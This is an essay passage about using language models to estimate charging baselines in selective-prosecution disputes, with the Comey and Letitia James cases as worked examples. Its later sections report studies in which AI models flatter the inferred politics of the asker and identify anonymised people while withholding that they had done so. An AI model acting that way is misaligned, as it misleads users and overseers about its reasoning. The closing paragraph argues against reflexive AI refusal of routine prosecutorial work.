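In the seashell case, the choice of comparators should hardly change the result. The set could be everyone who posted "86 47", everyone with a large following who posted it, or everyone who used such a slogan about any sitting president. As far as the public record shows, prosecutors charged nobody in any of these sets except Comey. Only a set containing him alone would give a different result. This consistency is a strong reason to think the charge was unusual, although it doesn't establish why prosecutors brought it.

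The word "defensible" is the weak point, because either side could submit 50 trivial variations of its preferred comparator set to create an impression of agreement. Counting how many sets favour each side is therefore meaningless. An analyst should instead give a reason for each condition for selecting comparators, ideally from a written charging policy, and show which condition changes the result.

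Courts already receive competing sets of comparators from the two sides, and the results are discouraging. Each side has a reason to propose an extreme set and hope the judge settles in the middle, as Petrova's case suggests. One remedy comes from baseball salary arbitration, where the arbitrator must choose one side's figure. If a judge had to adopt one proposed set whole, an extreme proposal would probably lose, though the judge might still be left with two bad choices.

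The sides also have unequal information. The government can search its own files for people it declined to charge, while the defence mostly knows about people in the news. It would be fairer if each side proposed criteria for choosing comparators instead of naming them, and someone independent applied both sets of criteria to the government's records.

**Swapped party labels.** The last safeguard is to swap the two groups' politics and ask whether the same rule still seems fair. The distinctions in *Judd* pass this test easily, because left-wing rioters who broke into an occupied Capitol would still have endangered more people than right-wing rioters who attacked an empty courthouse.

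The argument about Comey's novel holds up less well when the parties are reversed. If Biden's Justice Department had charged a conservative commentator over "8646" and cited his forthcoming thriller, probably few of the people who now defend the charge against Comey would have found the thriller persuasive, and some of Comey's defenders might have. Reversing the parties is useful mainly because it makes people notice that they are applying different standards.

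But a comparison rule can work the same way whichever party is in power and still be unable to detect bias. Limiting the comparison to statements about the sitting president has this problem, because almost everyone who wants to get rid of a sitting president is one of that president's opponents. A set limited to "86 47" posts would contain hardly any of Trump's allies, much as the government's proposed set in the arson case contained nobody from outside the group the government was accused of targeting. An analyst could use it to test whether prosecutors singled out Comey among Trump's critics, but not whether they go easier on the president's allies. Testing that requires including posts like Posobiec's from an earlier presidency, or threats that allies have made against other officials.

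## Building a baseline with a language model, step by step

Applying both sides' criteria to the same records would take a lot of reading. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could read thousands of files and apply one written rule to all of them. The mortgage case against Letitia James is a useful test case because both sides argued in detail about her comparators and no judge has ruled on their arguments. Judge Currie dismissed the case over Lindsey Halligan's appointment before any court had decided whether the prosecution was vindictive (The Straits Times, *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*, 2026). On 15 September 2026, an appeals court heard the Justice Department's attempt to revive it. Two of the three judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment doomed the case (Foretek, *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*, 2026).

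The procedure would have eight steps:

1. Describe the alleged conduct without naming anyone.
2. Collect charged and uncharged cases of similar conduct.
3. Extract the same facts from each case.
4. Hide names and signs of party.
5. Score how similar each case is to the defendant's.
6. Calculate the share charged, giving closer matches more weight.
7. Repeat the calculation under other inclusion rules.
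8. Publish the cases, scores and code.

### Describing the conduct

Prosecutors alleged that James told a lender that a house in Norfolk, Virginia, would be her second home and then rented it out as an investment property. Loans for investment properties usually cost more, and prosecutors put her gain at about $19,000, according to Particle.news' *Letitia James Moves to Toss Federal Mortgage Case as Vindictive Prosecution*. A neutral description would be "A borrower got a cheaper loan by calling a house a second home, then rented it out." James pleaded not guilty, but the description follows the allegation because the baseline concerns people who prosecutors believe did this.

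*Attorney General Letitia A. James' Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (James, 2025) proposed comparing James with people who had called a property a second home instead of an investment, whose conduct was widely reported or known to the Justice Department, and "who were not investigated or charged". A baseline's inclusion rule has to leave out the last condition because, like Comey's list of uncharged allies, it guarantees a charging rate of zero.

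The Department of Justice (2025) answered with nine factors from an appeals court's earlier ruling, including the strength of the evidence, the defendant's willingness to plead guilty and the prosecutors' resources. It added a tenth factor, whether the Virginia office that charged James could have charged the comparator. The department said this ruled out everyone on James's list except Senator Roger Wicker.

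The objection is fair if the question is how that one office behaves. But in her motion, James describes pressure from Washington, where the attorney general had appointed Ed Martin as a special attorney for mortgage fraud. If national officials chose the target, the comparators should include people the department could have charged in any district. An AI system can search under both rules, so nobody has to settle the argument first.

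### Collecting cases

The charged cases are easy to count and mostly unlike James's. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Mortgage Fraud* lists 47 mortgage-fraud cases among the 66,662 reported to it in fiscal 2025, down from 837 offenders in fiscal 2013. The median loss was $849,584, and only about seven cases involved less than $250,000. The category covers any lie told to get a home loan, as well as some scams against homeowners.

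One of the closer matches is a housing-authority vice-president who described an investment property as her main home when refinancing a $219,780 loan. Mortgage Professional America's *Housing authority VP sentenced for mortgage fraud, benefits theft* reports that she also hid other property she owned, stole benefits and submitted a false affidavit to investigators. Bill Pulte has cited a 2016 case in which a California woman falsely said she would live in several condos. But ProPublica found that she was secretly paid to act as a front for the real buyer, and that her defaults cost lenders more than half a million dollars.

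Most of the known uncharged cases come from journalists and concern allies of the president. In September 2025 ProPublica identified three members of Trump's cabinet with two primary-residence mortgages each. All three denied wrongdoing:

- **Lori Chavez-DeRemer**, the labor secretary, refinanced her Oregon home in January 2021 and bought one in Arizona two months later. Her spokesperson said that she and her husband had planned to retire there, but she then decided to run for Congress in Oregon.
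- **Sean Duffy**, the transportation secretary, bought a house in New Jersey in 2021 and another in Washington in 2025, after joining the cabinet. His spokesperson said the same bank held both loans and knew about his new job.
- **Lee Zeldin**, who runs the Environmental Protection Agency, has a 2007 loan on Long Island and a 2024 loan in Washington. A spokesperson said he had moved and had notified his mortgage company.

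James's motion also cites reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agreed to occupy two vacation houses as his principal residence at the same time. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton reportedly claimed three houses as main homes and a fourth as a second home, although he had listed the fourth for rent seven times since 2015. The fourth house is the closest match to the allegation against James.

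Trump himself took out loans on two neighbouring Florida houses seven weeks apart, in 1993 and 1994, and promised to make each one his principal residence. ProPublica found no sign that he had lived in either, and his agent's widow said they were "rentals from the beginning". The White House replied that both loans came from the same lender, and that the lender was unlikely to have agreed to defraud itself. The time limit for charging him expired long ago.

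These are good individual comparators, but nobody knows how many similar borrowers the reporters never looked at. *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance* (Elul, Payne and Tilson, 2023) came closer to a full count by linking mortgage records to credit files. It looked for borrowers who had promised to live in a newly bought home but had more than one main mortgage and still had their old address a year later. Such borrowers made up 6.8% of the sample in early 2006 and 2–3% after the housing bubble. The data stop in 2017 and contain no names. The method also misses the kind of statement James allegedly made, because it doesn't check borrowers' claims that a house is a second home.

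A language model can search dockets, news and audits for more cases. Results from COLIEE, an annual competition in legal information processing, give some idea of how well this works. In one task, teams receive Canadian court decisions with the citations removed and must find the cases that the judges cited. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026) describes a first search that combined two lists of 1,000 candidates for each decision and captured 99.1% of the cited cases in the development data.

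In *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025), a first search that kept 200 to 500 candidates found between 78% and 89% of the cited cases. Narrowing the list was much harder. Only about 42% of the cases that the 2026 winners finally chose were correct, and these made up about 42% of all the cited cases. Their method, described in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), discarded cases from the wrong years, ranked the rest by meaning, ranked the best candidates again and chose a separate cutoff for each decision.

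These scores probably understate how useful the searches would be here, because a judge cites only some of the cases that resemble the one at hand. *BriefMe* (2025) examined 80 searches in which two methods both missed the target case. In more than 75% of those searches, both methods still found at least one case on the same topic. One of the methods was BM25, a word-matching formula from 1994 that is much older than today's language models.

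But cases on the same topic can involve different conduct. A search for officials who committed mortgage fraud could easily return the defendant in Mortgage Professional America's *Former NJ mayor sentenced to prison for short sale mortgage fraud*, whose case involved a short sale, in which a home sells for less than the owner owes the lender. Someone would have to read the details to judge how similar the case was to the allegation against James. The best use of current models is to gather a broad set of possible matches and let people remove those that aren't comparable.

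Even the best search software cannot reach the closed government files on people whom prosecutors quietly passed over.

### Extracting the facts

For each case, the model would fill in the same form: the type of false statement, the money gained, any evidence that the borrower knew it was false, whether the borrower repaid the loan, any warning from the lender and any public office held. The form has to allow "unknown" as an answer, because a news story may not mention a warning that the lender gave.

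Models extract facts well when the text states them plainly. *The Judge Variable* (2025) tested a model on identifying whether an appeal court gave the father custody. The model scored 0.94 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 for human annotators, on a scale that combines the share of answers given that were right with the share of right answers found.

Language models do much worse when they have to infer something. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) had a model extract facts from 200 Slovak drink- and drug-driving judgments. The model put 52% of values in the right category with the first set of instructions, and 70% after legal researchers clarified the instructions.

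| Fact | First instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type | 91% | 95% |
| Substance used | 40% | 92% |
| Driver's licence status | 28% | 66% |
| Reason police checked the driver | 22% | 16% |

The last row is the most worrying for a mortgage baseline. To classify the reason, the model had to decide whether erratic driving suggested drunkenness or was only a traffic violation, and human annotators disagreed about that too. A mortgage baseline requires a similar judgement about whether a borrower lied or signed the forms without reading them. Real-estate lawyers told ProPublica that lenders sometimes encourage borrowers to call a second home their primary residence, which makes intent even harder to judge.

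Running the model twice would not reveal the problem. On the reason for the police check, agreement between two runs was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement with the reference answers was only 0.12. Knap and colleagues ran the model with minimal reasoning effort, so it might do better with more, but clearer categories would help any model. For a second set of judgments, about people who drove despite a ban, the researchers asked direct questions with fixed answer formats, and agreement with the reference answers was above 0.9 for most facts.

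The model should also save the passage supporting each answer, as Knap and colleagues' software does. For example, James's motion listed Wicker as a comparator because real-estate records reportedly showed two primary residences. The Department of Justice pointed out that the *New York Times* article cited in the motion also described loan documents in which Wicker had called the Virginia property a second-home investment property, and that the article attributed the discrepancy to a clerical error. A reviewer who saw both passages would probably have removed him.

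### Hiding names and party

The people or software scoring the cases should not see details that reveal whose case it is. California law already requires prosecutors to make a race-blind initial charging decision, using police narratives with names, race and skin colour removed. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested bc2, a program they developed that uses a language model to remove these details. Prosecutors used it on at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

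An earlier version, built by Chohlas-Wood and others in 2019, used fixed text patterns and name-recognition software and had to be adjusted for each police department. Without that adjustment, it left a name in 95.5% of the narratives in the new test, compared with 2.1% for bc2. In 3.3% of narratives, bc2 missed at least one name, reference to race or physical description that the law requires it to remove.

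Removing the words does not remove every clue. Walia and colleagues estimated how well someone could tell from the remaining information which of two arrested people in the same county was not white. Guessing at random would succeed 50% of the time:

| Information available | Correct ranking |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 82% |
| After removing what the law requires | 70% |
| After removing everything bc2 targets, including locations | 63% |
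| Only basic facts about the case and county | 53% |

Famous politicians are much harder to disguise. "A state attorney general who sued the president" identifies James without naming her, and a model trained on news articles could recognise her from the Norfolk house alone. It is safest to show the scorer only the completed form, with amounts in broad bands and no places or exact dates. Public office could appear as a level, such as "senior state official".

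Some identifying facts matter to the comparison, so the auditor has to restate them in general terms instead of deleting them. For example, Duffy's move to Washington to join the cabinet could become "the borrower took a job in another city". The auditor should then ask a different model to guess each person's name and party from the form, and publish how often it is right, because frequent correct guesses would mean the scores are not blind.

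### Calculating the rate

The similarity score becomes a weight between 0 and 1. The weighted charging rate is

p = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of case i, and yᵢ is 1 if prosecutors charged it and 0 if they did not. The next table applies the formula to the cases described above. The weights are invented, and "no" means that no charge had become public when the reports appeared.

| Case | Charged | Weight | Main reason for the weight |
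|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton's fourth house | No | 0.9 | Called a second home, listed for rent |
| Trump's Florida houses | No | 0.5 | Rented out, but called main homes, and long ago |
| Bessent | No | 0.4 | Two main homes at once |
| Chavez-DeRemer | No | 0.4 | Two main homes within two months |
| Duffy | No | 0.2 | New job; lender reportedly knew |
| Zeldin | No | 0.2 | New job; lender reportedly knew |
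| Housing-authority official | Yes | 0.3 | Investment property called a main home, plus other crimes |
| California buyer | Yes | 0.1 | Paid front for someone else, defaulted |

The weights add up to 3.0, and those of the charged cases to 0.4, so the rate is about 13%. To measure the uncertainty, the analyst first works out how many equally weighted cases would carry the same information:

n = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² = 3.0² / 1.56 ≈ 5.8

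With fewer than six effective cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 54%. This interval does not account for uncertainty about the weights.

Repeating the calculation under other rules takes a computer almost no time:

| Inclusion rule | Charging rate |
|---|---|
| All eight cases, weighted | 13% |
| All eight cases, equal weights | 25% |
| Leaving out the 1990s loans | 16% |
| Leaving out cases with an added fraud or other crime | 0% |
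| Only loans that the Virginia office could have charged | No cases |

None of these percentages is a real baseline, because two of the cases came from announcements of successful prosecutions and six came from journalists who went looking for the president's allies. If each of the six stands for 1,000 similar borrowers whom nobody wrote about, the rate falls from 13% to about 0.015%, far outside the confidence interval. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know what share of the uncharged people the search reached.

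National figures suggest that the true rate is very low. Minnesota Lawyer (2025) reported that federal courts convicted fewer than 3,000 people of mortgage fraud over about 12 years, while lenders wrote almost 100 million new loans. Elul and colleagues' 2–3% applies only to home purchases, and the 100 million includes refinancing, so this estimate uses a lower rate of 1%, or about a million loans with a false promise to live in the home. Even if every conviction had been for such a promise, prosecutors would have convicted no more than 0.3% of those borrowers.

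That is good evidence that a charge for this conduct is unusual. But most of the million borrowers probably never came to a prosecutor's attention, whereas James did. The most relevant rate for judging the decision to charge her is the one among borrowers whom investigators had already examined, which can be calculated only from the government's records of referrals and declinations.

The Department of Justice gave the court a list of low-value fraud, mortgage-fraud and theft cases, mostly from the Norfolk area between 2021 and 2024, as evidence of its priorities. The list would be a useful source of charged cases for a local baseline, but the baseline also needs a matching list of cases that the same office investigated and dropped.

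Even a complete set of referrals would not show how James came to be investigated. The department said that the charges concerned a different house from those in Pulte's referral, and argued that the prosecutor had therefore not simply adopted Pulte's theory. The change of house is also consistent with an investigation that began with a person and moved on to another property when the first allegation did not lead to a charge. A second baseline could show how often investigators who receive a tip about one house go on to check the borrower's other houses.

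The analyst should vary the instructions to the model as well as the inclusion rules. In another COLIEE task, Alshehri and colleagues' system had to pick the paragraphs of one case that supported a decision in another. After the competition, they changed the instruction so the models could choose several paragraphs instead of one, and their score rose from 0.34 to 0.56. If rewording the similarity instructions changes the charging rate by a similar amount, the analyst should report that next to the rate.

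### Predicting a charge

It might be quicker to give a model the anonymous form and ask whether prosecutors would bring charges, but published measurements of how well language models predict or simulate American charging decisions are hard to find. The nearest recent result is for verdicts in a set of Japanese civil cases about wrongful harm. Alshehri and colleagues' system correctly predicted 73.1% of them, a higher score than any official entry in the competition.

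Verdicts are easier to study than charging decisions because court records include both wins and losses. A model trained on charging decisions would have many indictments to learn from but few files that prosecutors had closed, so it might learn what an indictment looks like without learning what separates a charged borrower from an uncharged one.

Accuracy would also be a misleading measure. If prosecutors charged seven of 1,000 borrowers, a model that always predicted "no charge" would be right 99.3% of the time while missing all seven charges. A better test would hide the outcomes of some real cases from the model, then check whether prosecutors had charged about 10% of the people to whom it gave a 10% chance of being charged. Until a model passes that test on files from the relevant office, its predictions should not replace recorded outcomes in the formula.

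*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) may be the closest published work to a test of the whole procedure. It evaluates AI-assisted analysis of racial bias in sentencing for claims under California's Racial Justice Act, whereas a political baseline concerns party and the decision to charge. If anyone has tested the full procedure on political cases, the result is not widely known.

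### Checking and publishing the work

Human checking is likely to cost far more than running the model. Knap and colleagues had four law students annotate 400 short descriptions. Two students read each description independently, and another person settled disagreements. The software behind *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) processed about 330,000 Italian tax judgments, but two experts with doctorates in tax law checked only 50 of them, and only 20 of those were read by both experts.

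A mortgage baseline would need something in between. Suppose the search produces 500 plausible cases, two lawyers each spend 20 minutes on every case, and a third spends 20 minutes on each of the 100 cases where they disagree. That is about 370 hours, or $55,000 at $150 an hour. Most public defenders could not afford that, though a defendant with wealthy supporters could.

Checking a random sample can reduce the cost. Walia and colleagues used a second model to look for details that bc2 had missed, then corrected its results with a small random sample that people had labelled. In a simple version of this method, a model might find evidence of intent in 40% of 5,000 files. Lawyers then read 200 of the 5,000, chosen at random. If they find such evidence in 30% of the sample and the model had found it in 40% of the same sample, the analyst lowers the overall estimate by ten percentage points,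 to 30%, and widens the margin of error.

That works for totals, but one wrong answer about a heavily weighted case can change a small baseline, so people should read every charged case and every close match in full. In the James example, Paxton's entry rests on press reports, as Wicker's did, so someone should check his loan documents before anyone relies on a weight of 0.9.

The published version should include the dated inclusion rules, the exact model version, the instructions given to the model, every score, and the code. It should also list the cases that reviewers removed and why, so that a critic can put them back and recalculate the rate. Politicians' names can appear once the scoring is finished, because their cases are already public. Ordinary borrowers who were never charged should remain anonymous.

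## Where an AI-built baseline fails and what it could be used for

Publishing a baseline's scores and code lets critics find many of its mistakes. It does not help them find omitted records or errors that every available model makes.

### Recognising a famous defendant

Current models can often identify people even when their names have been removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had described themselves on Reddit, then told AI models to identify the speakers. When they masked the names in a sample of interviews whose speakers the models had been able to identify, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the sample. Without searching the web, three models named 15–28% of the 822 speakers. Senators and cabinet members probably appear far more often in training data than most of these people.

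Telling the models to protect privacy cut their accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already found it in a search. A scoring model could likewise recognise Letitia James and score her case differently without mentioning that it had recognised her. It might recognise her even without being told to identify her. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents sometimes linked anonymous records to people when nobody had asked them to.

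Heavier rewriting hides identities better than removing names. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, built a program that finds the details most likely to identify someone and replaces them with vaguer ones. They tested it on 53 real interviews whose speakers AI agents had identified. The three attacking models identified 26 to 40 of the speakers after ordinary name removal, but only zero to seven after the rewriting.

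The rewritten interviews kept only 72–76% of the information that the researchers wanted to preserve. In a mortgage file, the missing quarter might include the lender's warning to the borrower. An analyst should therefore first list the facts that matter to a charging decision, then check that the rewritten text keeps them. The analyst can also borrow a rule from *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), which masks texts about companies, and accept a masked text only if a model can no longer identify its subject. Some political cases will never pass this test. For example, no rewriting could disguise a former FBI director charged over seashells without removing the facts that make the comparison possible.

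### Party labels and the person asking

If a model might be able to identify whose case it is, the analyst needs to measure how much party affects its scores. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) gave models statements from Austrian politics with and without a party's name attached. The models rated the same statement more positively when it carried the name of the Greens or the centre-left party, and more negatively when it carried the name of the centre-right or far-right party. In an earlier experiment with human coders, only the names of the parties at the two extremes affected the ratings.

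Those models are old, but newer ones lean too. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also varied how the person asking described themselves. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans this often:

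| Who is asking | Share of questions closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody specified | 70–77% |
| "A progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "A conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

These were opinion questions, so the results do not show that a model would judge a Republican's false mortgage statement more harshly than a Democrat's. But they suggest that an analyst cannot correct for left-wing bias by subtracting a fixed amount, because the bias depends on who seems to be asking.

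The remedy is to score every anonymous form several times, with different party labels and different descriptions of the person asking, and publish how much the scores vary. Bias may have only a small effect on the final rate. In the James example, the six uncharged people were all Republicans. A model biased against Republicans might give each of them 0.1 more weight, which would lower the charging rate from 13% to 11% and make James look slightly more singled out. The small number of cases creates much more uncertainty in that example.

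### Invented and misread cases

An invented case can do more damage. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a lawyer who conceded that two AI tools had produced false citations in her experts' reports. She said she did not understand how to use the tools, and the experts had apparently not checked the citations. The judge excluded one expert's report, finding that the false citations had shattered his credibility.

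In the James example, one invented case with a weight of 0.9 would raise the charging rate from 13% to 33% if the model recorded it as charged, or lower it to 10% if not. Invented cases are easy to catch if every entry has a docket or document number and a person opens the document. Misread cases take longer to catch, because someone has to compare the document with the model's answers. As with the press reports about Senator Wicker, the document may also contain an innocent explanation that an earlier reader missed.

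### Several models, one mistake

Running several models is not a reliable substitute for human checking, even if it costs less, because the models may make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each misclassify 10% of cases and the analyst takes the majority answer. The majority will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases if the models' mistakes are unrelated, but in 10% if they all make the same mistakes. In the second case, their agreement will also make the answer look more reliable than it is.

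*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) repeated its analysis of 10,000 news episodes with four alternative models and got similar results. It calls this strong evidence that its conclusions do not depend on the choice of model. The agreement gives that claim some support, but the models would also agree if they all shared a bias, and all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned the same way.

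Having the models debate each other does not remove the difficulty. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) compared the ratings from a debate between models with those that Democrats and Republicans gave to news articles about political scandals. The partisans differed by about one step on the rating scale, and the debate usually ended between them. A rating between the two sides is wrong whenever one side is right, even if it looks balanced.

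Only a comparison with human judgements can reveal an error that all the models share. The cases people review must include some on which all the models agreed, because reviewing only the disagreements would miss these errors. The reviewers should come from both political sides.

### Who runs the system

A 2020 explosion at a Houston factory led to a lawsuit against the manufacturer 3M, which hired an engineer as an expert witness. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports that the engineer's ChatGPT history was about 350 pages long and included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury found 3M 30% at fault.

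A government could commission a baseline designed to clear it of selective enforcement. It holds the files on people it declined to charge, so it could supply only the files that suit it. It could try dozens of instructions and publish only the version that clears it. It could also keep the facts the same and assign the model an ideology. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with assigned ideologies in 432,000 simulated decisions, and found that the assigned ideology strongly affected how severe the models were. A defence team could use the same methods, though it would have far fewer records.

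Having someone independent draw the records and apply both sides' criteria, using software that logs every run, is a better protection than publishing the code. Published code would not show that a file was missing or that a trial run had been abandoned.

Opponents may also be able to obtain the instructions through the courts. In an environmental lawsuit against Shell, an expert used AI to choose which of the company's documents to study closely. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered her side to hand over her prompts, treating them as part of her method, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). Scarinci Hollenbeck reported that, as of early December, the order was on hold while a district judge reviewed it.

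### Charging to pass the test

Even if a baseline is honest and independent, a government that knows the auditor's threshold can stay just below it. Suppose investigators look into 20 opponents each year, the baseline charging rate is 10%, and the auditor raises the alarm when a year's result has less than a 5% chance of arising by luck. Normal treatment would produce about two charges a year. Five charges would trigger the alarm because the chance of five or more is 4.3%, but four would not because the chance of four or more is 13%. The government could therefore charge four opponents every year, twice the normal number, without triggering the alarm.

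Adding the years together helps. Twelve charges among 60 opponents over three years would trigger the alarm, because the chance of at least that many is about 1.5%. But by then the first defendants would probably have gone to trial.

A government could also change its methods in ways that comparing charging rates would not reveal. It could investigate critics for years without charging them, or charge them with offences so rare that there is nobody to compare them with. Officials could describe opponents' conduct in harsher language, which a model might extract as fact. An auditor can counter some of this by measuring referrals and investigations as well as charges, and by reading a random sample of the original evidence instead of officials' summaries. Keeping the alarm rule secret would make it harder to evade, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the test.

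### False alarms

Selective prosecutions may be rare even among politically sensitive cases, and a good test for something rare still produces many false alarms. Suppose prosecutors bring 1,000 sensitive cases and 20 of them are selective. The test catches 80% of the selective cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Selective | Not selective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
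| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 alarms are correct, but an alarm still raises the chance that a case is selective from 2% to about 25%. That justifies further investigation, but not dismissing the charges.

A clean result also needs care, because the test missed one selective case in five. A government would no doubt quote the 0.4% chance that an unflagged case is selective, but that chance was only 2% before the test.

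The same test's alarms are much more likely to be right in cases that already look suspicious. For example, if a senior official publicly demanded charges in 1,000 cases and 200 of them were selective, the test would give 160 true alarms and 40 false ones at the same error rates, so 80% of its alarms would be right. A baseline is therefore most useful alongside other kinds of evidence, such as an official's messages or a reopened file.

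The 80% and 5% are invented, and real figures would be hard to get. Measuring them requires many cases known to be selective or fair, and courts have found very few prosecutions selective. Researchers could plant a known bias in artificial records and see whether the test detects it. That would check the arithmetic and the model's reading of the records, but real political selection might look different from the planted bias.

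### What a US court would require

A party who wants to use an AI-built baseline in federal court would normally present it through an expert witness. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence then applies. The party must prove it more likely than not that the testimony:

- will help the judge or jury
- is based on sufficient facts or data
- is the product of reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

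Willkie's *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) warns that judges may exclude an expert's opinion if the expert cannot explain how the AI reached its output. In ongoing copyright litigation in California, the defendants argue that a witness is unqualified because he prompted ChatGPT and repeated its answers (Mealey's *Witness’s Reliance On AI Means He Can’t Be An Expert* (2026)). The authors suing them reply that using a language model for testing is no reason to exclude an expert on such models (Mealey's *Authors* (2026)).

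Sufficient data may be the hardest requirement for a political baseline to meet. Even an expert who could explain every prompt would struggle to defend using uncharged cases that came only from journalists.

Rule 702 does not clearly cover AI output that a party offers without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to such output. The judiciary invited comments on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. The Justice Department opposed it, predicting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported. Other critics feared that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts it would require, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

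In May the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to recommend the rule and redrafted it for further study. The new version would ordinarily require an expert after all, except in unusual cases where other proof, such as convincing validation tests, shows the system is reliable. At an October meeting, invited specialists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from the ordinary use of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

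Rule 707 might matter little here even if the judiciary adopted it, because the redraft's title refers to evidence "presented at trial" and judges usually decide selective prosecution claims before trial. But its draft note gives any judge a good checklist, which covers whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, whether independent evaluators have access, and whether the opposing party has received enough information about how the system works. If a baseline used a commercial model, others could be unable to reproduce its output as soon as the company withdrew that model. A saved copy of a model with downloadable weights would avoid this problem, and it could also process confidential files without sending them to an outside company.

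### Openness and false precision

The best argument for these baselines is that judges now receive hand-picked lists of comparison cases, like the one from Comey's lawyers, with no selection rule that anyone else could apply. With an open baseline, the two sides may still disagree, but they will know which case or condition they disagree about.

The best argument against AI-built baselines is that a number can make a weak comparison look strong. Everyone can see that a list of three names is a small sample, but "a 13% charging rate" sounds like a measurement, even if it comes from eight cases and weights that a model assigned. Such a rate also doesn't prove motive, an objection that the majority in *McCleskey* raised against a far larger study.

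This objection holds for percentages from small samples, but it does not justify going back to hand-picked lists. A small baseline should appear as a table of cases, with no headline figure. Nobody should convert it into a probability that the prosecutor had a political motive, because that would require an estimate of how common such motives are.

### Matching the use to the reliability

Defence lawyers could use a model now to search for possible comparators. A false lead wastes some of their reading time. Once a lawyer has checked a case against the court file, the motion can cite the file and need not mention the model.

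A checked baseline could help a defendant provide the "some evidence" needed to obtain government records in discovery. A false alarm at this stage does not free anyone directly, but the government may drop a sound case to avoid disclosure, as Petrova's prosecutors said they were doing. Judges could reduce that risk by first ordering a small set of closely matched files, or by reading them privately.

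The baseline could be used for routine audits by an inspector general, who would have the closed files that outsiders lack. In the example, the inspector general would need to read 65 flagged files to find 16 selective cases. That is manageable, and no defendant's freedom depends on the first result. The weakness, again, is that the inspector general may not be independent. Judges can appoint their own experts, but they do so for particular cases, so regular audits by such experts would probably require a new law.

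Prosecutors could run the comparison before they seek an indictment, when an error is easiest to correct. A flagged case would go to an experienced prosecutor outside the usual chain of command. However, an office might keep rewriting the file until it passes and then cite the clean result in court. The system should therefore save the first version, and a pass should count for very little.

When a prosecutor asks an AI system to draft an indictment or search a suspect's records, the system should not refuse solely because a baseline suggests selective prosecution. Most of the alarms would be false, the system would see only the records its user supplied, and some of the harm from refusing would fall on victims of real crimes. Törnberg and Schimmel's results also suggest that the system's judgement could change with the user's stated politics. It would do better to show the prosecutor the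 comparison, ask what distinguishes the suspect from people who went uncharged, and recommend independent review. If a user asks it to find something to charge a named critic with, however, the system can refuse without calculating a baseline, because the user has stated the purpose that Jackson warned about in 1940.
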